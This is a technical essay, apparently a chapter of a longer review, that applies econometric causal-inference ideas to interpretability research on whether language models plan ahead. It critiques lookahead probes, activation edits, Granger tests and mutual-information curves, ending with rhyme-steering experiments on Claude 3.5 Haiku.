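Sampled text contains real randomness because the model draws each token at random. If p is the probability the model assigns to a particular word, such as "like", and a is 1 when the model writes that word and 0 otherwise, then a − p averages zero whatever the prefix, so it is an observed shock. The model outputs p exactly, whereas an economist has to estimate how predictable a policy decision was.

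Regressing a later outcome on a − p gives a weighted average of the word's effects at different positions,

Σ p(1−p) × effect / Σ p(1−p).

A position where p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.25, while one where p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01. The estimate therefore mostly describes positions where the text could easily have continued differently. At a temperature of zero, there are no such positions, so there is nothing to estimate.

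This random draw affects the token, but it comes too late to vary the state that produced the probabilities. It does change the states at the next position, which the model computes from the new token. But it isn't a valid instrument for any one of those states, because the token enters at the bottom layer and alters every layer above it, and later positions can read them all. The draw identifies the effect of writing one word instead of another, but not the contribution of a single layer.

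### Correlation across positions

A tempting shortcut is to treat the hidden states as an ordinary time series and check whether earlier ones help to predict later ones. Clive Granger formalised this test in 1969. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, gives the standard definition: series j "Granger-causes" series i if

Var(error predicting i from all past data) < Var(error predicting i from all past data except j's).

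Despite its name, the test is about prediction, not causation. Elvira gives the example of breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If a researcher records only heart rate and blood pressure, one may appear to drive the other, although neither does. Omitting a variable from the middle of a chain causes a different mistake. Elvira simulated five variables, each driving the next, and hid the third. The test reported a direct link from the second to the fourth, although the second influenced the fourth only through the third. More data strengthened the evidence for this false link, with the test statistic growing from 19.1 with 2,000 observations to 799.8 with 50,000.

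For hidden states, the test can detect influence that doesn't exist or miss influence that does. If the researcher uses only a few recorded states, the text acts as a common cause, like breathing, and creates links between states that don't influence each other. If the predictor instead has the full text and is flexible enough to use it, adding a state can't improve the prediction, because every state is a function of the text. The feature at the line break in model A would then fail the test even though the rhyme depends on it.

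Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, show how strongly the text can produce such correlations. They centred and scaled the states φ of a layer and measured their autocorrelation, the average dot product of two states τ positions apart:

c(τ) = E[φ(T−τ) · φ(T)].

They first trained a small transformer on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, each generated from a tree of hidden variables. Each variable at the lowest level governs two tokens, each one at the next level governs four, and so on. In the fourth layer, the autocorrelation fell in steps at the distances where the variables' spans end, and the model's encoding of the variables explained 55 to 95 per cent of the autocorrelation. The steps appeared one by one during training as the model learned successive levels of the tree.

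Real text has no known tree, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used features from sparse autoencoders, which split a state into many, often interpretable, components. In five open models, the layers whose features stayed active over longer runs of tokens also had stronger autocorrelation. When the researchers shuffled the positions within each text, which preserves how often each feature is active, features no longer persisted much longer in deeper layers. This suggests that frequency alone does not explain the pattern. Removing one long-lasting feature from the recorded states lowered the autocorrelation by 3 to 13 per cent, while removing a short-lived one lowered it by less than 1 per cent.

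The removal is arithmetic on stored vectors and leaves the later state as it was, so it shows which features carry the correlation but not whether the earlier state affects the later one. Correlations predict the response to a small disturbance in physical systems at equilibrium, but Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a transformer is not such a system. They leave open whether layers with longer correlations also pass disturbances on over longer distances. Until someone establishes that link, a slowly decaying autocorrelation is a poor substitute for a response curve, though it is evidence about topics and other lasting properties of the text.

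The statistics of the states also change over the course of a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of the states at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary from text to text. This dimension rose steadily with position in both models they examined. The correlation between states a fixed distance apart also depended on their position in the text. An artificial series constructed to be stationary showed almost none of these changes.

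Pooling positions in one regression can therefore produce a spurious response. Suppose a feature grows stronger as a text proceeds, and the model's predictions also become more confident. The feature will then predict confidence at every horizon, giving a long, nearly flat curve, even if neither affects the other. Comparing states at the same position in different texts removes this trend, but not the influence of the text itself. The proof that local projections and VARs estimate the same response also assumes stationary series, so the two methods may disagree on nonstationary states like these, even with unlimited data.

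Lubana and colleagues also found that the preceding 500 states explain up to 80 per cent of a state's variance. They use this predictability to split each state into a part that can be predicted from the context and a new part. The new part resembles the forecast error of a VAR, but it isn't a shock to the state, because the newest token and the rest of the prefix completely determine it.

### A structural VAR for activations

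Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, try to recover causal structure from recorded states alone. They treat each state as a linear mixture of underlying features, z(t), which follow the equation

z(t) = D₁z(t−1) + … + Dₚz(t−p) + Mz(t) + ε(t).

The D matrices hold the delayed effects of features at earlier tokens. M holds the effects of features on one another at the same token, which may not run in a circle, and ε(t) is noise, independent across features and tokens. Solving for z(t) gives

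z(t) = (I − M)⁻¹[D₁z(t−1) + … + Dₚz(t−p) + ε(t)],

where I is the identity matrix. This is a structural VAR with forecast errors (I − M)⁻¹ε(t) and shocks ε(t). The difference from economics is that an economist observes the series, whereas Song and colleagues must estimate the features as well.

Their theorem, an extension of earlier work, describes when the data determine the features, up to their order and scale, and the causal links between them. Besides requiring the fitted model to use as few links as possible, it has four conditions:

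- The features have a smooth joint probability density that is positive everywhere.
- Past features change this density in sufficiently many different ways.
- Links are sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.
- Two features linked at the same token do not have identical sets of delayed causes.

Hidden states don't strictly meet these conditions. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many prefixes of a given length, so the states cannot have a density that is positive everywhere. Assuming such a density might be acceptable as an approximation, but the interpretation of ε(t) is a more serious problem. In a transformer, whatever earlier features fail to predict comes from the newest token, from tokens too far back to be in the equation, and from nonlinear computation on the prefix. These sources tend to move many features at once, and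 none of them is a shock to a single feature.

The estimator also relies on the shape of the noise. Independent normal shocks of equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation, so we couldn't tell from the data which combination of them is a shock to which feature. Song and colleagues therefore assume a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024) show in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* that this strategy depends on linearity. Without linearity, assuming that the shocks are independent and non-normal doesn't restrict the data, because some nonlinear function of independent random numbers can reproduce any set of variables. They also construct slightly nonlinear systems in which every estimator of this type is badly biased, even though the data give no reason to reject the linear model.

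On simulated data that obeyed their equation, Song and colleagues recovered the features with an average correlation of about 0.9 at up to 1,024 dimensions. They then fitted the model to states from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, over 50 million tokens, with delays of up to 20 tokens. In American legal texts, they found a delayed link from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed". The coefficient for this kind of legal pattern was about 20 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients, compared with 0.54 times for a plain regression on sparse-autoencoder features.

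The method is evidently good at finding patterns of this kind. But appeal rulings often end by affirming the lower court's decision, which would link the "appeals" and "affirmed" features even if the model never used the earlier one to compute the later one. Editing the "appeals" feature and checking whether "affirmed" changes would show whether the model does use it. The headline coefficients also don't form a response curve, because Song and colleagues keep only the largest coefficient across the 20 delays.

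### Making a shock by editing

A random edit changes the state independently of its prefix. After the model computes h(t), the experimenter adds s × v, where v is a chosen direction and s is a random number, and lets the model continue. The regression now uses s as the variable x. The design is a randomised trial if s takes two values, such as 0 and 4, and noise injection if s follows a normal distribution. Either way, the estimate needs no controls, although controlling for the prompt can make it more precise.

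Randomising s makes the effect of the edit causal, but it doesn't establish what the edit changed. Activation patching copies an entire state from another run, including information about the line's topic and length as well as its rhyme. A steering vector is narrower, but the directions for different features overlap, so pushing towards "rabbit" may also push towards other animals or other rhymes. Attributing the effect to the intended feature requires assuming, as with an instrumental variable, that the edit affects the output only through that feature. One check is to swap the line-break states of two poems whose first lines rhyme with each other. If only the rhyme matters, the swap should not change either poem's ending.

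An edit can also produce a state that the model never reaches by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the state at (1, 0) and the vertical coordinate from the state at (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates can lead outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention in trained models, and all three shifted the states away from their natural distribution.

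Such a shift is harmless if the rest of the network doesn't respond to it. For example, when the next step multiplies the state by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 changes nothing. The shift is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural states don't. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that classifies an input as A if any of three units is active and as B otherwise. Genuine A inputs activate only units 1 and 2. Adding the average difference between A and B states to a B state changes the answer to A, as expected. In one of their two examples, though, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which no genuine input activates, so the experiment doesn't show how the network normally recognises A.

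Another construction by Grant and colleagues is more troubling for response curves. In it, the same edit appears harmless in one context but switches the answer to an unrelated class in another. In a language model, such an edit could do nothing visible for 20 tokens and then change the output once a suitable context arrived, which would look like the late peak of a stored plan. Large edits seem more likely to cause such problems, and Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some features by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited states diverge from natural ones and repeating each edit in different contexts, though they concede that nobody can test every context. For one type of intervention, they also reduced the divergence by penalizing it during fitting, with no loss of accuracy, but a smaller divergence does not guarantee that every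 hidden pathway stays inactive.

One way to monitor divergence is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an edited state a lies from the mean μ of natural states, allowing for their covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags states with D above 2 by default, which is too low a cut-off for long vectors. If the d numbers in a state are independent and normally distributed, D is typically about √d, or 32 for a state of 1,000 numbers, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly every natural state. Calibrating the cut-off on held-out unedited states is safer.

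### What a linear estimate means in a nonlinear model

Suppose the edit is well targeted and random. A local projection still fits a straight line to the relationship between its size and the outcome, and in a language model that relationship is unlikely to be straight. Let Ψₖ(x) be the average outcome at horizon k after an edit of size x. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that, if x is an observed shock, the linear coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes of this curve:

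βₖ = ∫ ω(x) Ψₖ′(x) dx, where ω(x) = Cov(1{X ≥ x}, X) / Var(X).

Here X is the random size of the edit, and 1{X ≥ x} equals 1 if X is at least x and 0 otherwise. The weights are never negative, add up to one and are largest at the average edit size. The estimate is therefore positive if larger edits always raise the outcome, even if the relationship is nonlinear. The weights depend only on the distribution of X, so they are the same at every horizon, and a researcher can compare estimates across horizons.

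The estimate depends on which edits the experimenter chooses. If X is either 0 or δ, the estimate is [Ψₖ(δ) − Ψₖ(0)]/δ, which weights the slope equally at every point between the two. Suppose a rhyme changes only when the edit exceeds 3 units. An edit of 1 unit has no effect, so the estimate is 0. Edits of 4 and 8 units both always change the rhyme, but they give slopes of 0.25 and 0.125 per unit because the same effect is divided by the size of the edit. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.004, because it rarely exceeds 3. All four estimates are correct averages of the same curve's slope, but an experimenter who tried only the small edit or the noise might conclude that the state hardly matters.

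The sign of an edit also matters. Two well-known measures of news about US defence spending depend heavily on a large positive shock at the start of the Korean War, so the curves estimated from them mostly describe military build-ups, not cuts. Similarly, edits that only strengthen a feature provide little evidence about what happens when the feature is absent. Combining positive and negative edits can be worse. If pushing a state by +4 and by −4 spoils the rhyme equally often, a regression on the signed size of the edit gives an estimated effect of zero. This mistake is easy to make with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero without an edit and rises in both directions. For small edits, it grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so halving an edit cuts the measured response to about a quarter.

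A regression with an added squared term can still get the sign of the slope wrong. For a standard normal shock X, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that the slope estimated at size x averages the true slopes with weights 1 + xX, which are negative whenever xX is below −1. If the true curve always rises but flattens out, the fitted curve can turn downwards at large x, so strong edits appear to backfire. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning a few positive and negative sizes and reporting the average outcome for each.

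The weights are also no longer guaranteed to be non-negative when x is a shock only after controlling for other variables, unless those variables cannot predict the residual, even nonlinearly. An unedited hidden state is far from meeting this condition, because the prefix predicts it perfectly through a highly nonlinear function. When an instrument is used, its average value should rise steadily with x. Steering strength may not meet this requirement, since a moderate push can activate a feature while a very strong one disrupts the model and suppresses the feature.

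In *Nonlinearity in Dynamic Causal Effects*, a comment on the paper, Kitagawa, Wang and Xu (2025) ask how to accommodate causal effects that change over time. Economists can't rerun a past year to measure such changes. With a language model, an experimenter can repeat an edit at the same position in the same text, then do the same at other positions. This makes it possible to measure how the effect changes instead of averaging over it.

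## Predicting later tokens from a hidden state

Most of the early evidence that language models look ahead comes from probing experiments, which leave the model's hidden states unchanged. A researcher records hidden states while a model runs, trains a probe to predict the token k positions later, and plots the probe's accuracy against k. The method takes little compute because a single pass over a text supplies a training example at every position. The resulting curve looks much like a response curve, but it measures how well hidden states predict later tokens, not how much they influence them.

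### Building a lookahead probe

The researcher first runs the model over many texts and stores the state h(t) at a chosen layer and the token at position t+k. The texts can be human writing or the model's own output, but only the model's own output is relevant to planning, because a model can't plan what somebody else wrote.

The next step is to train a separate predictor for each horizon. The simplest is linear:

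P(token at t+k is w) = softmax(Wₖh(t) + bₖ) at w.

The matrix Wₖ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts Wₖ and bₖ to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of −log P for the tokens that occurred.

Finally, the researcher tests each predictor on text it has not seen. Holding out whole documents is safest, because neighbouring positions share most of their context, and splitting a document position by position would put near copies of the test examples in the training set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's best guess is right, or top-5 accuracy, the share in which the right token is among its five best guesses.

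### A local projection without a shock

With least squares in place of the softmax, the probe for a single word w becomes

1{token at t+k is w} = μₖ + βₖ′h(t) + error,

where the left-hand side equals 1 if the word occurs and 0 otherwise. This is a local projection with the hidden state as x and no control variables. But the prefix completely determines h(t), so no part of the state is a shock, and βₖ has no causal interpretation. Economists would call the probe a direct forecast.

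Probing studies also report accuracy instead of βₖ, and the two can diverge. Suppose a random edit raises the chance that a line ends in "rabbit" from 10 to 30 per cent. The response is 0.2, but "not rabbit" is the better guess with or without the edit, so knowing whether the edit was made doesn't make guesses more accurate. Conversely, a state that the model never uses can predict the rhyme perfectly, as in the previous section's imaginary model B.

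Because the model computes h(t) from the prefix, the state can't contain more information about a later token than the prefix does:

I(h(t); w(t+k)) ≤ I(w(1), …, w(t); w(t+k)).

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. At a temperature of zero, the prefix determines the entire continuation. If the state still distinguishes every prefix, an unlimited probe could recover the prefix, run a copy of the model and predict every later token, so the curve would never fall. A probe's horizon therefore depends on how powerful the probe is, as well as on the model.

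### The first lookahead probes

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For each layer and each of the next four tokens, they trained linear probes on 100,000 positions in the Pile, a large text collection, and tested them on another 1,000. A probe that scores all 50,400 vocabulary tokens directly has about 206 million weights, or roughly 2,000 per training example. A second type of probe, which predicts the final-layer state at the later position and passes it through the model's own output layer, has about 17 million weights and did about as well.

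Pal and colleagues got better results with a different kind of decoder. They trained a "soft prompt" of ten artificial token vectors, put the recorded state in the last position and let the rest of GPT-J continue from there. If the state comes from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in", a successful run produces "New York". At the best layer, this method identified the token after next more than 48 per cent of the time. A bigram model, which guesses from counts of adjacent token pairs, did so 20.1 per cent of the time.

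The soft prompt still scored 46.9 per cent four tokens ahead, but this doesn't establish a long horizon. When the researchers tested the fourth token, they added the first three to the prompt, so GPT-J could use them. A linear probe at the same horizon receives only the hidden state. The flat curve therefore partly reflects how well GPT-J continues text it is given.

Pal and colleagues also sampled only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The soft prompt recovered the token after next 26 per cent of the time when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time when that confidence was above 90 per cent.

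In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to compare the base version of Llama 2 7B with one trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. The probes used states from layer 28 of 32 to predict the second, third and fourth tokens ahead in each model's own text. Their predictions were better for the RLHF model. *ParaScopes* (2025), a study of what activations encode about future text, describes this difference as a change in how models represent future information.

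Li and colleagues' simpler explanation is that RLHF models write more predictable text. When an RLHF model continues its own text, its most likely token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. RLHF models also repeat phrases across answers. Among 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 on average.

Li and colleagues also trained probes on each model's states to predict the other model's text. The base model's states predicted the RLHF model's tokens better than the reverse, which they take as a sign that the RLHF model may retain only part of the base model's information. But the two tests used different text as well as different states, so the result could also arise if the RLHF model's text is easier to predict. Comparing both models' states on the same text would be more informative. The experiment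 shows that a state can predict words without containing a plan to write them, since the base model did not write the text its states predicted.

### Attributes of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, probed for properties of an entire response instead of single tokens. They recorded the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and used small neural networks to predict six attributes:

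- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
- which of four animals appears in a story
- which of five answers the model chooses after an explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement is correct

The probes beat random guessing in the base and chat versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Within each family of chat models, the probes did better on larger models. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their responses, but their definition of planning requires only that the state encodes a later attribute, and they leave open whether the state affects the response.

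If a prompt asks for "yes" or "no" in English or French, a probe can distinguish "oui" from "yes" by detecting the language. To rule out this shortcut, Dong and colleagues asked for an analysis before the answer, so that the first token would not reveal it. The prompt itself can still reveal the attribute. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" is likely to get a longer answer than a request for a date, and a difficult question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe could learn both patterns from a state that only represents the question.

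The probes also predicted response length and the choice of animal far better than the models did when asked directly. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between implicit planning and self-awareness. But the probes were trained on many examples of the models' behaviour, while the models had at most a few in the prompt. An outside observer with the probes' training data might also have beaten the models' own estimates.

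In another test, the researchers applied the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpreted this as global planning, followed by local writing and then renewed clarity. But they had trained these probes only on states from the end of the prompt. The same information may take a different form in the middle of a response, where these probes could miss it. Training a new probe for each position would test this explanation.

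### Eight tokens into a chain of thought

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured a curve over distance in chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. They studied the open model Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained by reinforcement learning on 12 tasks, ranging from general knowledge to counting digits. Their probe, Tele-Lens, predicts each of the next eight tokens:

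P = softmax(GeLU((h + e(k))A)B × L).

A compresses the state to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple nonlinear function, B expands the result back to the state's original size, and L is the model's own output matrix. The vector e(k) specifies the horizon to predict. This design gives the smaller model's probe about 1.8 million weights per layer, far fewer than a full linear probe. All eight horizons share A and B, so the estimates are not separate regressions, and this may smooth the curve.

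For the smaller model, top-5 accuracy was above 50 per cent for the next two tokens and generally declined after that. It stayed high for longer in two artificial tasks, Parity and Cycle. In Cycle, the model follows arrows between numbered points, writing lines such as "27. v_346 -> v_131". Most of this line is template, so a probe can predict the arrow and the "v" without information about which point comes next. The longer horizon may therefore reflect the format instead of a plan for the route. Xu and colleagues attribute the longer horizon to the tasks' recognisable patterns, but they don't report a token-frequency baseline that would show how much of the accuracy the template explains.

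Xu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" planning horizon. The token curve is weak evidence for this, because it averages over all the tokens at a given distance, and most of them may need no planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* notes that in such studies the probe's designer fixes the horizon in advance. Lines differ in length, so the rhyme word falls at different distances, and a plan for it would barely affect the average at eight tokens.

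The Parity results are stronger evidence. The task is to say whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string, and the smaller model works through the string digit by digit. A probe for the final answer assigned it probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, then 0.97 after the last. The prompt contains the entire string, so it determines the answer from the start, but the probe couldn't extract the answer until the model had finished counting.

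Parity is a good test because it is hard for the probe as well as the model. If a probe had succeeded early in the count, that would have been hard to explain unless the model had already worked out the answer. On easier tasks, the probe might compute the answer itself. Probes did find an early signal of the answer on multiple-choice questions about everyday or academic knowledge. Their predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a rough impression rather than the result of a planned argument.

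That signal is useful even if it has no causal role. Xu and colleagues let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. At one setting, the model skipped reasoning on 16.2 per cent of the everyday-knowledge questions and none of the Parity problems, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

They also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from its first few states. This worked for Parity but not for Cycle. In Parity, longer strings need longer counts, so the length of the reasoning can be inferred from prompt length. In Cycle, it depends on how far apart two points are, which can't be inferred from the length of the prompt. Reliance on prompt length could also explain part of Dong and colleagues' success in predicting response length.

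### What lengthens the curve

A probe can seem to predict distant tokens well just because some tokens are common. Ma and Rui therefore compared linear probes on general text from the Pile with a token-frequency baseline, which always guesses the most frequent tokens regardless of the hidden state. The probes' accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens it was indistinguishable from the baseline in every layer of all three models. The probes' success in decoding rhymes therefore does not reflect a general ability to predict text eight tokens ahead.

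Later tokens can also be predictable from the text alone. For example, anyone who knows the phrase can guess that "York" follows "Madison Square Garden is located in New". A text-only baseline controls for this with a second predictor trained on the preceding tokens instead of the hidden state. The bigram model used by Pal and colleagues is a minimal version because it conditions on only one token. A small language model trained to predict the token at t+k would be a fairer baseline.

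A gap between the two predictors means that the model has already done some of the computation needed to predict the later token and that the text-only predictor has not. The state need not contain any information that is missing from the text.

Topic causes the same problem over longer distances. A state in an article on tax law can predict the word "tax" 50 tokens later because the subject persists, as in the correlations that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured. A probe trained on articles about tax may have learned a list of words to expect. Testing it on topics absent from its training data removes this advantage. Dong and colleagues did something similar by training on one dataset and testing on another, for instance training on school mathematics and testing on competition problems. Accuracy fell but remained above chance. Both datasets still contained the same type of task, so a probe that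 had learned to recognise difficult questions could also have scored above chance.

Label leakage occurs when the probe has access to the answer in a form the researcher did not intend. This can happen when the probe is trained and tested on neighbouring positions of the same text, which Xu and colleagues avoided by never splitting a problem between the training and test sets. The length of a Parity string can also leak the answer, and splitting the data this way does not prevent that, because string length predicts reasoning length equally well in new problems.

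A flexible probe may learn the task from its training data instead of relying on information already in the model's hidden state. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. For a lookahead probe, the researcher could assign each word in the vocabulary a random "future" token and train the probe to predict it from the state at that word. The pairing is arbitrary, so the probe can succeed only by memorising it. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on these random tokens from its accuracy on real text gives a score called selectivity. A probe that does well on both tasks has low selectivity, so its accuracy on real text reveals little about the model.

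Dong and colleagues instead varied the size of their probes and found that accuracy levelled off at 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the type of attribute. They infer that the patterns are easy to extract. But even a probe with eight units has about 33,000 weights for a state of 4,096 numbers, so a small number of units doesn't rule out memorisation.

| What may inflate the horizon | Control | Studies that used it |
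|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | Token-frequency baseline | Ma and Rui |
| Familiar phrases | Text-only baseline | Pal and colleagues, with token pairs only |
| Text that is easy for any model to predict | States from another model | Li and colleagues |
| Shared topics or wording | Different datasets for training and testing | Dong and colleagues |
| A next token that reveals the answer | Prompts that ask for an analysis first | Dong and colleagues |
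| Overlap between training and test texts | Separate problems | Xu and colleagues |
| A flexible probe | Control task, or probes of several sizes | Dong and colleagues, with sizes only |

A probe that passed all these checks would show that a state contains information the model has computed, so that state would be a good candidate for editing.

### Mutual information between compressed states

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues try to avoid these problems by not training a probe at all. They first compress the model's states into a small number of codes, using a neural network that learns to reconstruct the states from the codes. One compressor assigns each prefix one of 256 codes, based on the states at all its positions and in all layers but the last. Another assigns one of 64 codes to the final-layer state that determines a later token. They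 then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and compute

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

The result is zero if the codes are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. They repeat the calculation for later and later tokens to get a curve, then divide the curve by its highest value.

They applied the method to small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In one task, the model continues sentences from an invented grammar. The mutual information was highest for the first token the model wrote and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. A model with more than twice as many parameters showed the same rapid decline.

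In the other task, the prompt lists the connections of a random network, and the model must write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes with two intermediate points, the prefix code was more informative about the second than the first, so the signal did not fade steadily. On longer routes with four intermediate points, it remained informative about all of them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

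Each network contained two valid routes and at least one decoy leading elsewhere. When a model had found one valid route, the prefix code shared more information with the other valid route than with a decoy: 7.6 times as much on short routes and 1.45 times as much on long ones. The decoy is a useful control because the prompt includes the connections of all the routes. The difference suggests that the code reflects which routes reach the goal. But the model never wrote the second route, so information about it can't be a plan for the output.

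Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that their method avoids a weakness of probes, which can learn a relationship that the model doesn't use. Their compressors learn only to reconstruct states, without information about which later state goes with which prefix, so they can't memorise the pairing. This is an advantage over a large supervised probe. The method also ranked the strength of relationships correctly in tests with a known answer, in which the researchers assigned recorded states to artificial variables. It did so even when each value corresponded to 16 unrelated texts.

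The second weakness is that a probe's score depends on how hard its target is to predict. The paper illustrates this with a variable X that has ten equally likely values, and two targets. The first target is always zero. The second equals X half the time and zero otherwise. A probe predicts the first target perfectly, although X contains no information about it. It predicts the second poorly, although X contains 1.66 bits of information about it if zero is not one of X's values.

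A baseline solves this problem without abandoning probes. Mutual information is the uncertainty about a target y minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known:

I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y | h).

An ideal token-frequency baseline has a cross-entropy of H(y), and no probe can have an expected cross-entropy below H(y | h). The probe's gain, the baseline's cross-entropy minus its own, is therefore at most I(h; y). In the example, the best possible probe gains nothing on the first target and reduces cross-entropy from 2.66 bits to 1 bit on the second, a gain of 1.66 bits. Top-1 accuracy would miss this gain, because always guessing zero is right half the time, as often as the best probe. Raw probe scores are therefore misleading, but a probe's gain over the baseline can provide a lower bound on I(h; y), the quantity that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues estimate.

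They also tested probes on the grammar and found them clearly better than chance only for the first token. However, each probe received all the prefix's states at once, padded with zeros when the prefix was short, for a total of hundreds of thousands of numbers per example. The poor results may be due more to this unwieldy input than to a general weakness of probes.

Mutual information does not control for the influence of the text. The prefix code summarises states from the first layer upwards, including early states that are still close to the tokens themselves, so it may capture the content of the prompt as much as anything the model has computed from it. In the route task, the prompt determines which points lie next to the goal, so even a summary of the prompt alone could help predict the end of the route.

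The later states also depend on the tokens the model has written in the meantime. Once it has chosen the first point of a route, the network largely determines the remaining points. If the prefix affected only that first choice, the prefix's code would still be informative about every later state. The curve therefore mixes influence carried by the states, influence carried by the text, and correlations that involve no influence of the states.

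Compression also discards information, a problem ordinary probes don't have. On the short routes, the compressor reduces an average of about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. The typical reconstruction error is 0.75 times the size of the original, compared with 0.47 for the grammar. The compressor is trained to preserve whatever varies most, so it could easily discard a plan for a single word. Because the losses differ between tasks, differences between their curves may come partly from the compressors. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore limit their claims to trends within each task.

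Dividing by the highest value can make a weak relationship look persistent. If the mutual information were close to zero at every horizon, the rescaled curve could still be flat and near 1. Estimation error adds to this, because counting pairs in a finite sample makes even independent codes appear related. With K and M possible codes and N samples, the estimate is too high by approximately

(K − 1)(M − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

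For 256 and 64 codes, this excess is 0.12 bits with 100,000 samples and 0.01 bits with a million. It is about the same at every horizon, so it resembles a plateau. The paper prints this formula with the opposite sign, and applying its correction as printed would double the error. The effect on the published curves is probably small, since the samples were large and most results are uncorrected. Shuffling the pairs and recomputing the mutual information would show how much of a plateau is due to chance.

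For natural text, the paper finds that the earlier states most informative about the next token are in the last layers and at the most recent positions. Its calculation doesn't support its further conclusion that, within the last 16 positions, most of the information comes from the final one. The information that the first 15 positions add to the final one equals the information in all 16 minus the information in the final one. The paper instead subtracts the information in the first 15, which gives what the final position adds to them. The low value it reports would then suggest that the earlier positions already contain most of the information.

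A text-only baseline, which runs the same procedure on the prompt's tokens instead of the model's states, would show how much of the persistence in the route task comes from the task itself. Repeating the procedure on the states of a randomly initialised transformer would show how much comes from the architecture.

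## Changing one hidden state and following the text

A probe can predict the upcoming rhyme from a hidden state even when that state has no effect on the later text. To test whether it has an effect, an experimenter has to change the state, let the model continue generating, and count how often the later text changes. Rhyming couplets suit this kind of test because the rhyming word comes at the end of the second line, and experimenters can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

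### Three kinds of edit

Activation patching starts from two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance a first line ending in "fright" and the same line ending in "fear". The experimenter runs the model on the "fear" prompt and records its hidden state h′ at one layer and position. During a run on the "fright" prompt, the recorded vector then overwrites the model's own state at the same place:

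h(layer, position) ← h′(layer, position).

The experimenter samples many second lines and counts how many rhyme with "fear".

Steering adds a vector to the state and keeps the rest of it. The experimenter runs the model over many lines from rhyme family A and many from rhyme family B, averages the states at the chosen place within each group, and adds a multiple m of the difference:

h ← h + m × (mean for B − mean for A).

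With m = 1, this moves the average A state exactly onto the average B state. Averaging removes what is specific to a single line, so a steering vector carries less unrelated information than a whole patched state. The vector still contains every systematic difference between the two groups.

Suppression with injection changes features instead of whole hidden states. Lindsey and colleagues obtained the features from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the model's feed-forward networks using sparsely active features, 30 million in this case. They suppressed a feature by clamping it to a negative multiple of its original value, and injected another by switching it on where it would normally be inactive.

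Each of these edits is a shock at one position. The response is the share of lines that end on the target with the edit minus the share that do without it.

### The line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues first kept the second line of the "rabbit" couplet as the model had written it and measured how edits at the line break changed the probability of the line's last word. They then let the model write the line again, sampling 500 lines per edit. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly sampled poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases.

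After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the unedited model wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither edited line rhymes with "light", but both lead sensibly to their last word. If the edit had only forced the last word, the model would have written something like "Illuminating the peaceful green".

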